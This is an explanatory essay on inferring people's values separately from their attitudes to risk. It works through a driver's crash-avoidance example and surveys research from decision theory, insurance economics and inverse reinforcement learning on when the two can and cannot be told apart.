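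Under expected value, the machine accepts a delay of up to 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 minutes. With the exponential form, the longest acceptable delay *d* satisfies $e^{0.01d} = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 11.52 = 6.26$, so *d* is about 183 minutes. CPT gives a 50% chance of a loss a weight of 0.454, so the machine accepts up to 0.454 × 252, or about 114 minutes. Under CVaR, the worst 10% of trips now all include a crash, so the machine accepts up to 100 minutes.

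The same steps give the delays for other risks:

| Assumed model | Inferred crash cost (minutes) | Delay accepted at 1% risk | At 10% | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Exponential disutility | 244 | 10 | 72 | 113 | 183 |
| CPT | 252 | 10 | 43 | 65 | 114 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The exponential model and CPT give almost the same estimate of how bad the driver considers a crash, but at a 10% risk one predicts that she will accept a delay of 72 minutes and the other 43. Even a correct estimate would not be enough to predict what she does, because her choices also depend on how she takes the odds into account.

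The crash cost inferred using expected value is ten times the one inferred using CVaR, yet both models predict the same choices when the risk of a crash is at most 10%. If that risk is *p*, the worst tenth of trips contains all the crashes, which make up a share *p*/0.1 of it. The CVaR score is then 20 + (*p*/0.1) × 100, or 20 + 1,000*p*, which equals the expected cost when a crash costs 1,000. Above 10%, the worst tenth consists entirely of crashes, so the CVaR score stops rising while the expected cost keeps rising.

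Real roads have crash risks far below 10%. A learner could watch the driver choose among such roads for years, test its predictions on new trips and find no errors, even if it had assumed the wrong model. When the roadworks arrived, the expected-value machine would send her on a detour of more than eight hours to avoid a crash that she might consider no worse than a delay of 100 minutes. Only choices at higher risks could distinguish the two explanations. The two models' predictions match exactly at low risks because a crash is the only thing that can go wrong on the back road. If traffic also made the journey time vary, CVaR would give extra weight to slow days too, and the predictions could differ at lower crash risks.

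### How caution turns into dislike

Suppose the driver judges trips by their worst tenth and considers a crash as bad as losing 100 minutes. A learner that assumes she maximizes expected value will infer that she considers it as bad as losing 1,000, because that would explain why she gives up ten minutes to avoid a 1% risk. The learned reward function mixes up what she values with how she weighs uncertainty. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this error for robots that move among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious.

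The error affects whichever outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the same driver loses five minutes when the car park at work is full, and nothing else can go wrong on the trip. If the car park is full every day, the learner will correctly infer that a full car park is as bad for her as a five-minute delay. If it is full one day in a hundred, the learner will infer that it is as bad as a 50-minute delay, even though she dislikes the wait equally in both cases.

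The learner makes the opposite error when a person takes too little account of a risk. Suppose a second driver considers a crash as bad as a 1,000-minute delay, but treats a 1% chance of crashing as if it were 0.1%. She will accept a delay of at most one minute to avoid that risk, so an expected-value learner will infer that she considers a crash only as bad as a 100-minute delay. If she ignored the risk completely, the learner would conclude that she did not mind crashing.

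The same rule applies to good outcomes. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, students typically valued a 95% chance of winning 100 dollars at 78 dollars. An expected-value learner that did not know the size of the prize would infer that it was worth 78/0.95, or 82 dollars, to them. From their valuation of a 5% chance of the same prize, it would infer 280 dollars. For a loss of 100 dollars, it would infer a loss of 160 dollars from their answers when the chance is 5% and 88 dollars when it is 95%. Caution therefore lowers the inferred value of an uncertain outcome, making good outcomes seem less attractive and bad ones seem worse, while risk-seeking raises it. With money, the learner could notice the mistake by comparing its estimates with the actual amounts. It has no such check on how bad a crash is for the person, because that is what it is trying to infer.

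When people weight probabilities, the size of the error also depends on the risks they face. Suppose the driver follows CPT and a crash is as bad for her as losing 252 minutes. An expected-value learner will infer 1,000 minutes from her choices at a 1% risk, 429 at 10% and 229 at 50%. She will seem to mind crashes less as the roads become more dangerous, although only the odds have changed. Above a risk of about 38%, where CPT begins to underweight the probability of a loss, the learner will underestimate how bad a crash is for her rather than overestimate it.

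Health economists face a similar problem when they ask people how much they would pay to reduce a risk of illness. They usually assume expected utility, which implies that people will pay more for a given reduction when the initial risk is higher. An earlier survey found that people pay less. Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2006), in *Willingness to pay for reductions in health risks when probabilities are distorted*, show that probability weighting can explain this result, because people are especially sensitive to changes close to certainty. They calculate that when the initial risk is 0.5%, people respond to a small change about 3.8 times as strongly as they would without weighting. They advise caution about this number because the weighting function they used came from experiments with larger probabilities. The exact number does not affect their warning that an economist who wrongly assumes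 expected utility will attribute the effects of weighting to the shape of the utility function.

The direction of the error is harder to predict when the learner has to estimate several preferences at once. Xiao and Fukuda (2015), in *On the cost of misperceived travel time variability*, analysed 4,176 choices between routes by 232 car commuters in Japan. The commuters saw each route's average time and how often it had made them early or late in the past 100 days. In the best fit without probability weighting, a minute of lateness was as bad as 11.3 minutes of travel, a ratio Xiao and Fukuda had not seen in any other study. With a flexible weighting function the ratio was 6.0, so part of the apparent dislike of lateness was pessimism about the odds.

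The model without weighting also gave almost no cost to arriving early, so it understated the total cost of unreliable journeys by about 24%, even though it exaggerated the cost of lateness. In a second version, where the value of time changes gradually over the day, leaving out the weighting overstated the total by about 8%. Singh and colleagues found shifts in both directions when they fitted a risk-neutral and a risk-sensitive model to people following an erratic car in a driving simulator. For one cautious driver, the risk-neutral model put half as much relative weight on getting too close to the car in front as the risk-sensitive model did. For another driver, it put two and a half times as much.

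### Counting caution twice

Engineers often make a robot's planner cautious as a safeguard, for instance by having it minimise CVaR instead of expected cost. Tung and colleagues note that such methods make the planner sensitive to risk but do not model the risk sensitivity of the people whose preferences it serves. If the learner assumed that those people maximise expected value, the learned reward function may already include their caution, in which case the planner adds more.

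Using expected value, the machine first infers from the driver's choice that a crash is as bad as 1,000 minutes of delay. It then plans with CVaR at α = 0.1, which treats the 1% risk as 10%. The back road now scores 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 120 minutes, so the machine accepts a delay of up to 100 minutes to avoid it, while the driver accepts only 10. If she judges trips by CVaR, the machine also accepts ten times as much delay as she does at every other risk. At 10%, for example, it accepts 1,000 minutes where she accepts 100.

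Each step looks reasonable on its own. The crash cost correctly predicts her choices when used with expected value, and CVaR is a standard way to plan cautiously. An engineer who checks the steps separately could miss the problem.

Government regulators have had the same problem. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser criticised how US agencies estimated cancer risks from pollution. Assessors made a cautious assumption at each stage. Some assumed, for example, that a person spends a whole lifetime at the most polluted spot. These margins multiply, so if a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles the expected value of each, the result is 32 times the expected risk. Senior officials at the Environmental Protection Agency usually saw only the final upper bound, so it was hard for them to tell how much caution it included.

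Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that exaggerated risk estimates can reduce safety, because agencies spend money and attention on small risks while neglecting more serious ones. They wanted assessors to measure risks separately from deciding how cautious to be. For the driver, the equivalent is to infer the crash cost using her own decision model, and then choose the planner's attitude to risk openly. If she judges trips by CVaR, the inferred cost is 100 minutes. A planner that also uses CVaR will then accept a ten-minute delay to avoid a 1% risk of a crash, as she does, while one that uses expected value will accept only one minute.

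## Can a reward function absorb a person's risk aversion?

The choice of decision model might hardly matter if the reward function were flexible enough. The expected-value learner was wrong about the driver when it could adjust only the penalty for a crash. If it could assign a separate reward to each kind of trip, those rewards might account for her caution, and the learner might predict her choices correctly while still modelling her as risk-neutral.

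A reward function can absorb a person's risk aversion for a single decision, provided that the person follows expected utility. The driver's disutility for a trip of *z* minutes is $e^{0.01z}$, so the learner can give a 20-minute trip a reward of −1.22, a 30-minute trip −1.35 and a trip with a crash −14.07. The back road's expected reward is then 0.99 × (−1.22) + 0.01 × (−14.07) = −1.35, the same as the main road's. When roadworks raise the risk to 50%, a machine that maximises expected reward accepts a delay of up to 183 minutes, as she would. Their choices match because maximising expected utility is the same as maximising expected reward when each outcome's reward is its utility.

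### Why relabelling fails over a sequence

In most reinforcement learning tasks, the return accumulates step by step. The usual reward function is *Markovian*, meaning each step's reward depends only on the current state and action. The utility of the total return generally cannot be written as a sum of such rewards.

Suppose a person values the square root of her total reward, and can take either a sure 5 or a 50% chance of 11. Her choice depends on how much she has already earned:

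| Reward so far | Utility of the sure 5 | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √5 = 2.24 | 0.5 × √11 = 1.66 | Sure 5 |
| 100 | √105 = 10.25 | 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √111 = 10.27 | Gamble |

She switches once she has earned a little more than 10. If the offer is the same state each time, no Markovian reward function can reproduce both choices, because the reward for the sure option would have to be both higher and lower than the average of the rewards for winning and losing the gamble. Past earnings don't affect this comparison, since they add the same amount to both sides. If she gets the offer equally often after earning 0 and after earning 100, she picks each option half the time, and a learner that ignores her earnings and uses the Boltzmann model infers that she is indifferent.

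Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that the problem is general. (They have separate theorems on how sensitive inference is to small errors in the decision model.) A cautious version of a reward function should rank certain outcomes in the same order as the original, since more is still better. It should differ only in the spacing between them, because the spacing decides whether a sure middling outcome beats a gamble. Let $G_1(\xi)$ and $G_2(\xi)$ be the returns of a trajectory ξ under two reward functions, with a discount factor γ that multiplies the reward *t* steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. The theorem says that if γ is at least 0.5 and the two returns rank all trajectories in the same order, ties included, then there are numbers $a$ and $b > 0$ such that

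$$G_1(\xi) = b\,G_2(\xi) + a$$

for every trajectory. The order fixes the spacing, so a machine that maximises expected return makes the same choices under both reward functions. It follows that no Markovian reward function has a return equal to the square root of another's return, or to its logarithm or any of the other standard risk-averse utilities.

For example, suppose γ is 0.5 and three actions earn 10, 5 and 0. Earning 10 once and then 0 forever gives a return of 10, and so does earning 5 at every step (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …). Any reward function that ranks action sequences the same way must preserve this tie. The steps after the first carry as much total weight as the first, so the new rewards must satisfy $r(10) + r(0) = 2\,r(5)$. The middle reward must stay halfway between the others, whereas a concave version would move it closer to the top. When γ is at least 0.5, earning any intermediate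 reward at every step ties with some sequence of the best and worst actions, so the best and worst rewards determine all the others.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs this condition on γ, and consider it mild because engineers typically use values of 0.9 or more. But some lower limit is necessary. At γ = 0.1, an early difference in reward outweighs all later differences, so rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 rank all trajectories the same way as rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, even though the spacing is different.

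The engineer could set a weaker standard and require only that the reward function make the person's actual policy optimal. Skalse and Abate show that this is easy for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, by giving 0 for each action she takes and −1 for every other action. But such a reward function only records what she does. It would give the driver 0 for the main road and −1 for the back road whatever the risk of a crash, so it couldn't be used to evaluate a new road. Skalse and Abate require the reward function to rank all policies correctly, partly because training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments. The ranking of the other policies therefore matters.

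### Adding the running total to the state

The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, many of which are impossible in any particular environment. Skalse and Abate point out an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state. The state then determines how much the person has earned, so the reward for a step can be the resulting increase in utility. Ignoring discounting, the reward for taking the sure 5 is √5 − √0 = 2.24 in the state she reaches with nothing and √105 − √100 = 0.25 in the state she reaches with 100. These increases add up to the square root of her total earnings. However, the engineer has to know the environment in detail to specify these rewards, and the same rewards would produce different behaviour in another environment.

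A more general remedy is to make the running total part of the state. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) traces this idea to work by Bäuerle and Ott on CVaR in 2011, which Bäuerle and Rieder extended to expected utility in 2014. Lazzati and Metelli (2024) describe the construction in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*. Each state *s* becomes a pair (*s*, *y*), where *y* is the reward so far. The new reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the utility of the final total. An ordinary risk-neutral planner for this enlarged problem finds the policy with the highest expected utility in the original one. The contradiction disappears because the offer of a sure 5 now appears as two states, one with a total of 0 and one with 100.

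People seem to consider what they have already earned when they make choices. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step task with money as the reward, and 10 of them gave answers that depended on the amount collected so far. The group was small and unrepresentative, but the effect appeared even in a very small task.

With this remedy, the number of possible reward totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, though Lazzati and Metelli keep it manageable by rounding rewards to a grid. Exponential utility avoids the problem because, as *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) explains, it turns a sum of rewards into a product. Past rewards then multiply the score of every option by the same factor, so without discounting the planner can ignore them.

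The running total is also hard for a learner to track, because it is a sum of the rewards the learner is trying to infer. The learner can observe the total directly only when the reward is something visible, such as money. It must also track the total the person cares about, which could be today's earnings, this year's earnings or her lifetime wealth. An engineer who settles these questions is still choosing a decision model and encoding it in the state.

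### Choices that no utility function fits

Even with the running total in the state, the planner averages rewards using the true probabilities. It can therefore represent expected utility, but not every rule that weights probabilities. Allais's 1953 example proves this. He asked people to choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Option | 500 million francs | 100 million francs | Nothing |
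|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | – | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people choose A and D. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of 100 million at 1, and let *x* be the utility of 500 million. Preferring A to B requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10*x*, so *x* must be below 1.1. Preferring D to C requires 0.10*x* > 0.11, so *x* must be above 1.1. No utility function satisfies both conditions. The running total does not resolve the conflict, because all four options start from the same total and lead to the same three outcomes.

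Probability weighting removes the contradiction. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function for gains, choosing A implies that *x* is below 1.47 and choosing D implies that it is above 1.05, so any value in between fits both choices. Their value function, estimated from far smaller prizes, would put *x* at 4.1 and wrongly predict B. The model therefore needs a more sharply curved value function for sums this large.

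The engineer could still try to keep the reward function by splitting "nothing" into two outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain 100 million might feel worse than winning nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail. If *x* is 1.2, a reward below −1 for the more painful outcome reproduces A and D. But this reward depends on both what happened and what the person could have had. Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind *modal*. They prove that an ordinary reward function can reproduce a modal task in any one environment, but that no single reward function can do so in all environments unless the dependence on what was possible makes no real difference.

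A person who weights probabilities can still use the running total to carry out her plan. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that for CVaR, and for a broad class of rules that weight outcomes by their rank, some optimal policy needs only the current state and the running total. Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz (2025), in *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation*, prove a similar result for far more general objectives. But to find the policy, their planner has to track the whole probability distribution over states and totals. A person's policy can therefore depend only on the current state and the running total even when no utility of the total explains why she prefers it.

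How often people make Allais's choices depends heavily on the questions. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments and called the finding fragile. It is most likely to appear with large hypothetical prizes. In 1989, John Conlisk put the original questions to 236 students, using dollars instead of francs, and 44% chose A and D while 7% chose B and C. Blavatskyy and colleagues report that when Huck and Müller used small sums in a laboratory in 2012, only 5% to 8% of participants chose either combination. The pattern tends to reverse when the risky options divide the probability evenly between the best and worst outcomes. This reversal doesn't help the engineer, because no utility function fits B and C either.

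Random error can also imitate one form of the paradox, the *common ratio effect*. People prefer a sure 3,000 dollars to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, although the second pair is just the first with the chances of winning divided by four. In a Boltzmann model with expected utility in the exponent, dividing the chances by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four. Someone who takes the safer option 80% of the time in the first pair will therefore take it only 59% of the time in the second, even though her preferences haven't changed. To avoid this problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues asked 900 people to value gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect (*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, 2024).

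Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that valuations have biases of their own. They prefer to count the effect only when the majority choice switches from the safer option to the riskier one, which Boltzmann noise cannot cause. By this stricter test, 41% of 143 earlier studies still show the effect and 7% show its reverse. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, have since tested 2,102 people on a much wider range of gambles. They found Allais's pattern near his original probabilities and the opposite pattern across much of the remaining range. Neither expected utility nor its leading alternatives predict this combination.

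### From small stakes to large ones

A utility function can also fit every choice a learner has seen and still predict absurd choices in other situations. Suppose a person turns down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 110, at any level of wealth. Rabin proved in 2000 that if she maximises the expected utility of her wealth, with a concave utility function, she must also turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or winning any sum, however large.

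A rougher version of his argument starts from her refusal, which means that the next 110 dollars would add no more utility than the last 100 did. Since each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, a dollar at the top of this 210-dollar range is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at the bottom. She refuses at every level of wealth, so the same fall recurs every 210 dollars. All possible winnings together are then worth at most 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310 times as much to her as one dollar is now. Likewise, each dollar becomes at least 10% more valuable with every 210 dollars she loses. Losing 1,680 dollars is therefore at least 210 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,402 times as bad for her as losing one dollar is now, which is more than any prize can make up for. Rabin's tighter calculation lowers the loss to 1,000 dollars.

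Even if the refusals hold only from $2,100 below her present wealth to $21,000 above it, she will still refuse to risk $2,100 for an even chance of winning $14 million.

A learner can go wrong when it extrapolates from a fitted utility curve. If the person is indifferent between taking and refusing the small bet, exponential utility fits with $c$ = 0.0009 per dollar. Suppose a machine then uses this function to divide her savings between cash and shares, where the shares' returns are normally distributed and average 5 percentage points a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 18 points. It will put about 1,700 dollars into shares, whether she has ten thousand dollars or ten million.

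Economists disagree about what Rabin's theorem refutes. Schechter (2006) recounts in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that Cox and Sadiraj replied that the theorem is a problem for expected utility of wealth but not for expected utility of income. If a person judges each bet by what it adds or takes away, her refusals at different levels of wealth all reflect the same fact about small gains and losses, so they imply nothing about large ones. This reply defends expected utility theory, but it requires the engineer to know that she judges each bet separately rather than by its effect on her running total.

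Giving up expected utility does not solve the problem by itself. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to general alternatives to expected utility. Rabin suspected that loss aversion was the main cause of caution over small bets. Under CPT with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the person refuses to risk 100 dollars to win 110, but will risk 1,000 once the prize exceeds about 2,700. Her reference point moves with her wealth, so a dollar does not keep losing value to her as she grows richer.

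## Can choices alone separate values from attitudes to risk?

A learner that cannot represent a person's caution within her reward function has to estimate her values and her attitude to risk separately, using only the choices that the two produce together. It can succeed only if they are *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. That depends on which choices the learner observes and which decision models it considers.

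### Choices at one level of risk

The driver's choice to accept a ten-minute delay to avoid a 1% risk of a crash determines only the product *wc* = 10, where *w* is the weight she gives to the risk and *c* is how bad she considers a crash, in minutes. Even a lifetime of her choices at that risk would only let us estimate the product more precisely, without separating *w* from *c*.

Now suppose the crash stays the same but the risk varies, and she accepts a delay of 10 minutes to avoid a 1% risk, 43 minutes to avoid a 10% risk and 114 minutes to avoid a 50% risk. She must be giving the 10% risk 4.3 times the weight of the 1% risk, whereas someone who minimises expected loss would give it ten times the weight. Her choices still don't determine the overall scale of the weights. Weights of 0.04, 0.17 and 0.45 fit if she considers a crash as bad as a 252-minute delay, but weights half as large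 fit equally well if she considers it as bad as a 504-minute delay.

A trade-off between certain outcomes sets the scale of her values, because all the standard models give a certain outcome a weight of 1. If she would accept a delay of at most 252 minutes to avoid a certain crash, then *c* is 252. No learner will observe her driving towards a certain crash, but it may be able to ask her about the trade-off or find a situation in which the same harm is certain.

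Even then, the learner may not know how she treats the odds. The calculation so far assumes that every minute of delay is equally bad. If a delay of *z* minutes is instead as bad as *z*², so that long delays are disproportionately bad, and each weight *w* is replaced by *w*², which leaves certainty with a weight of 1, then she accepts a delay *d* if *d*² is at most *w*²*c*². This is the same condition as before. Her choices between a sure delay and a risk of a crash could therefore come from a pessimist who treats a 1% risk as 4%, or from an optimist who treats it as 0.16% but especially dislikes long delays. Both consider a crash as bad as a 252-minute delay.

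The pessimist and the optimist choose differently when every outcome of a gamble brings some delay. If a road has an even chance of a 10-minute or a 30-minute delay, the pessimist would accept a sure delay of up to 19 minutes instead, while the optimist would accept at most 16.

### The trade-off method

In 1996, Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe used gambles of this kind in their *trade-off method*, which measures how bad each outcome is for a person without first estimating how she weights probabilities.

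Suppose two routes cross a drawbridge. Route A delays the driver by 20 minutes if the bridge is up and 10 if it is down. Route B delays her by only 5 minutes if the bridge is down, but by longer than route A if it is up. The learner lengthens that delay until she finds the routes equally good, which happens at 26 minutes. It then raises route A's 20 minutes to 26 and repeats the question, and this time she is indifferent when route B's delay is 30 minutes. If *D*(*z*) is how bad a delay of *z* minutes is and π is the weight she gives to the bridge being up, her two answers imply

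$$\pi\,[D(26) - D(20)] = (1-\pi)\,[D(10) - D(5)] = \pi\,[D(30) - D(26)]$$

The weight cancels, so going from 20 to 26 minutes is as bad for her as going from 26 to 30. More questions would extend the scale. The learner does not need to know how often the bridge is up, or how often she thinks it is.

Once we know her scale, we can use her choices to work out the weights she gives to probabilities. If she is indifferent between a sure 26 minutes and a gamble with a 40% chance of 30 minutes and a 60% chance of 20, she gives the 40% chance a weight of one half, because 26 lies halfway between 20 and 30 on her scale.

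The method needs π to be the same in both questions, which CPT guarantees as long as the raised bridge is always the worse outcome. It also assumes that her score for one route does not depend on the other, and the large experiment by Peterson and colleagues is evidence against this. Each question depends on the previous answer, so an early mistake distorts everything after it. A learner that can only watch will rarely see such a series of choices.

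### Evidence from insurance

Insurance menus come closer to such a series than driving does, because they offer the same customer several levels of protection at different prices. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) used data from a large US insurer to separate the curvature of people's utility from the weights they give to probabilities. The study covered 4,170 households that first bought both car and home policies from the company in the same year, 2005 or 2006. Each household had chosen a deductible, the part of a claim that the customer pays, for each of three kinds of cover. The researchers estimated each household's chance of making a claim from more than a million yearly records per line of insurance. The average chance for each kind of cover ranged from 2.1% to 8.4% a year.

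Their method needs a menu with at least three deductibles. Suppose a household with a 5% chance of a claim pays $200 for a policy with a $1,000 deductible, and would pay at most $50 more to lower the deductible to $500. The household could have no curvature in its utility and treat the 5% as 10%. It could also use the true 5% and have a coefficient of risk aversion of 0.00222 per dollar, which plays the same part as the rate in exponential utility. A third deductible, of $250, separates the two explanations. To lower the deductible from $500 to $250, the household would pay at most another $25 if it overweights the risk, but only $18.61 if its utility is curved, because curvature matters less as the possible loss shrinks.

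When Barseghyan and colleagues allowed only curved utility, they estimated a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.0129. When they also let decision weights differ from the probabilities, the estimate fell by 95%, to 0.00064. Under exponential utility, a person with the higher coefficient would refuse to stake $54 on a coin toss whatever the prize, while a person with the lower one would have a limit of about $1,080. Under the estimated weights, households acted as if a 2% chance of a claim were 8%, a 5% chance 11% and a 10% chance 16%.

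The fitted models agree at one level of risk and separate on either side of it. These are the largest amounts, in dollars, that a household would pay to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500:

| Chance of a claim | Expected saving | Curved utility only | Curved utility and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 34 | 57 |
| 5% | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| 10% | 50 | 131 | 104 |
| 12.5% | 62.50 | 154 | 114 |

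A researcher who saw only households with a 5% risk could not have chosen between the last two columns.

When Barseghyan and colleagues changed their other assumptions, the weighting estimates hardly moved but the curvature estimates changed a lot. The curvature almost vanished when they halved the amount of random error, which they modelled with the Boltzmann formula, and it tripled to 0.002 when they assumed that every claim was for $750. The data therefore give good evidence that these households overweighted small risks, but much weaker evidence about the curvature of their utility functions.

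It is also unclear where the extra weight comes from. The households may have known their risks and given them extra weight, or they may have overestimated them. Barseghyan and colleagues point out that this makes no difference to predicting simple choices like these but matters for policy, since teaching people about their risks helps only if they have the risks wrong. Loss aversion could also contribute. The researchers could reject one version of it, in which people compare outcomes with what they expected, as the *only* cause, because it implies almost no extra weight on very small risks. They could not measure how much loss aversion adds to probability weighting. In one working-paper version, they had reported that loss aversion was "nonexistent", but in their June 2011 draft they state that the data cannot separate it from weighting without strong assumptions about the shape of each.

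Studies that allow only expected utility tend to find strong risk aversion in such data. *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice* (Cohen and Einav, 2007) took this approach with car insurance and found more absolute risk aversion than other estimates in the literature. Probability weighting does not appear in every setting. Barseghyan and colleagues cite a 1994 study of insurance for home telephone wiring that found little evidence of it, but also a 2010 study of bets on US horse races in which weighting fitted better than curved utility. *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, found that different models fit the data in different contexts, according to Butt's digest summary (2018).

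Other researchers have tried to separate different quantities. *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences Using Choice from Insurance Menus*, by Ericson, Kircher and colleagues, shows how to distinguish people who dislike risk from people who face more of it, using only their choices of insurance plan. The method needs no claims records and does not assume that people's expectations are accurate. *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* (Schneider and Sutter, 2026) measured two traits besides risk aversion in 658 adolescents. These were prudence, a preference for bearing an unavoidable risk when one is better off, and temperance, a preference for keeping independent risks apart. Both were strongly related to the adolescents' health, addictive behaviour and handling of money. Leaving them out could give misleading conclusions about how risk preferences relate to behaviour, so a single measure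 of risk aversion may not be enough, even where the data identify it.

### When the decision model could be anything

All these methods start from a family of decision models with a few unknown parts. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer without such a family. Their learner is given the person's full policy, which specifies exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help. It has to split this policy into a reward function and a *planner*, their name for the decision model.

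They prove that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof is one line long, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. Three of the pairs that fit are particularly simple:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner outputs her actual behaviour regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
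- Both signs are reversed, so she gets −1 for whatever she does, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

If any planner *p* and reward function *R* produce the driver's behaviour, so does the *anti-rational* pair, in which she wants the opposite of *R* and her planner does the opposite of what *p* would do. In this pair, she wants to crash but plans so badly that she consistently avoids it. Both pairs predict the same choice on every road, but a machine that accepted the anti-rational one would arrange a crash to help her. If the learner cannot rule out any reward function, then whatever policy it follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

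When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Running a planner on a reward function yields the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three pairs above add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are close to this minimum. A realistic account of a person must specify much more, such as how strong each of her biases is and in which situations. It is therefore probably longer, and a learner that prefers short programs will not choose it. The anti-rational version of that account adds only two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple.

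The claim that a realistic account must be longer has been argued but not proved, since nobody has formally defined a realistic account. The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could design one that expresses the right answer in a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such a language would not be reasonable. Counting running time as well as length does not help. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex does not help either. That rule excludes the three simple pairs, but it allows mixtures of them, and it allows the anti-rational pair whenever it allows the original.

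### What kind of assumption escapes the result

A learner can separate values from attitudes to risk by making what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which concern what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observing behaviour cannot establish these assumptions. People constantly make them about each other, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some of them.

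One such assumption could concern how people think. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win, and have worked out that her cards probably beat his. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident manner that his cards are better. She takes the same action even though these aims are opposite. Someone who could read the procedure in her head might see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob, but they would still need to know which parts of the procedure stand for cards and which for Bob's manner, and behaviour does not show this either.

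A learner that considers only expected utility, CPT and coherent risk measures makes a normative assumption. In all three, a person who faces no uncertainty chooses the outcome she prefers. If the driver chooses a sure 20-minute trip over a sure 30-minute one, each model implies that she prefers the shorter trip. Considering only these models therefore rules out both the anti-rational pair and the planner that ignores rewards.

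The pair that rewards her for whatever she does is harder to exclude, because its planner is an ordinary risk-neutral one. To exclude it, the learner also has to restrict the reward function, for example by making it depend only on minutes and crashes, not on which road she takes. With both restrictions, the theorem mostly no longer applies. Choices can then rule out a whole model, as Allais's choices rule out expected utility. The remaining problem is that different combinations of weights and values can explain the same choices, but observing suitable choices can distinguish between them.

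Algorithms that estimate values and risk attitude together have a fair chance of separating the two, but only because they restrict the possible decision rules to a list. If the list omits the rule a person actually uses, the learner will settle on a wrong rule even with better data.

### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that decisions without risk can reveal even less than risky ones, although risk creates the tie between weights and values. They consider an emergency-room doctor who has to decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If every test were conclusive, all competent doctors would treat the same patients, whether they thought it worse to miss a heart attack or to treat someone unnecessarily. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm can then reliably recover how the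 doctor compares these mistakes from any number of decisions.

Doubtful cases reveal the comparison. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats every patient whose probability of a heart attack is above some threshold. If the threshold is 20%, a missed heart attack must be four times as bad for her as an unnecessary treatment, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. To find the threshold to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

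$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common patients near the threshold are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then $p_c$ = 1, and 74 decisions locate the threshold to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If nine patients in ten are obvious cases, the number rises to 738.

If the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, and the learner knows that she ignores the other tests, the learner can still recover the comparison from about as many decisions as before. If the learner does not know what she ignores, it can still recover the comparison under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

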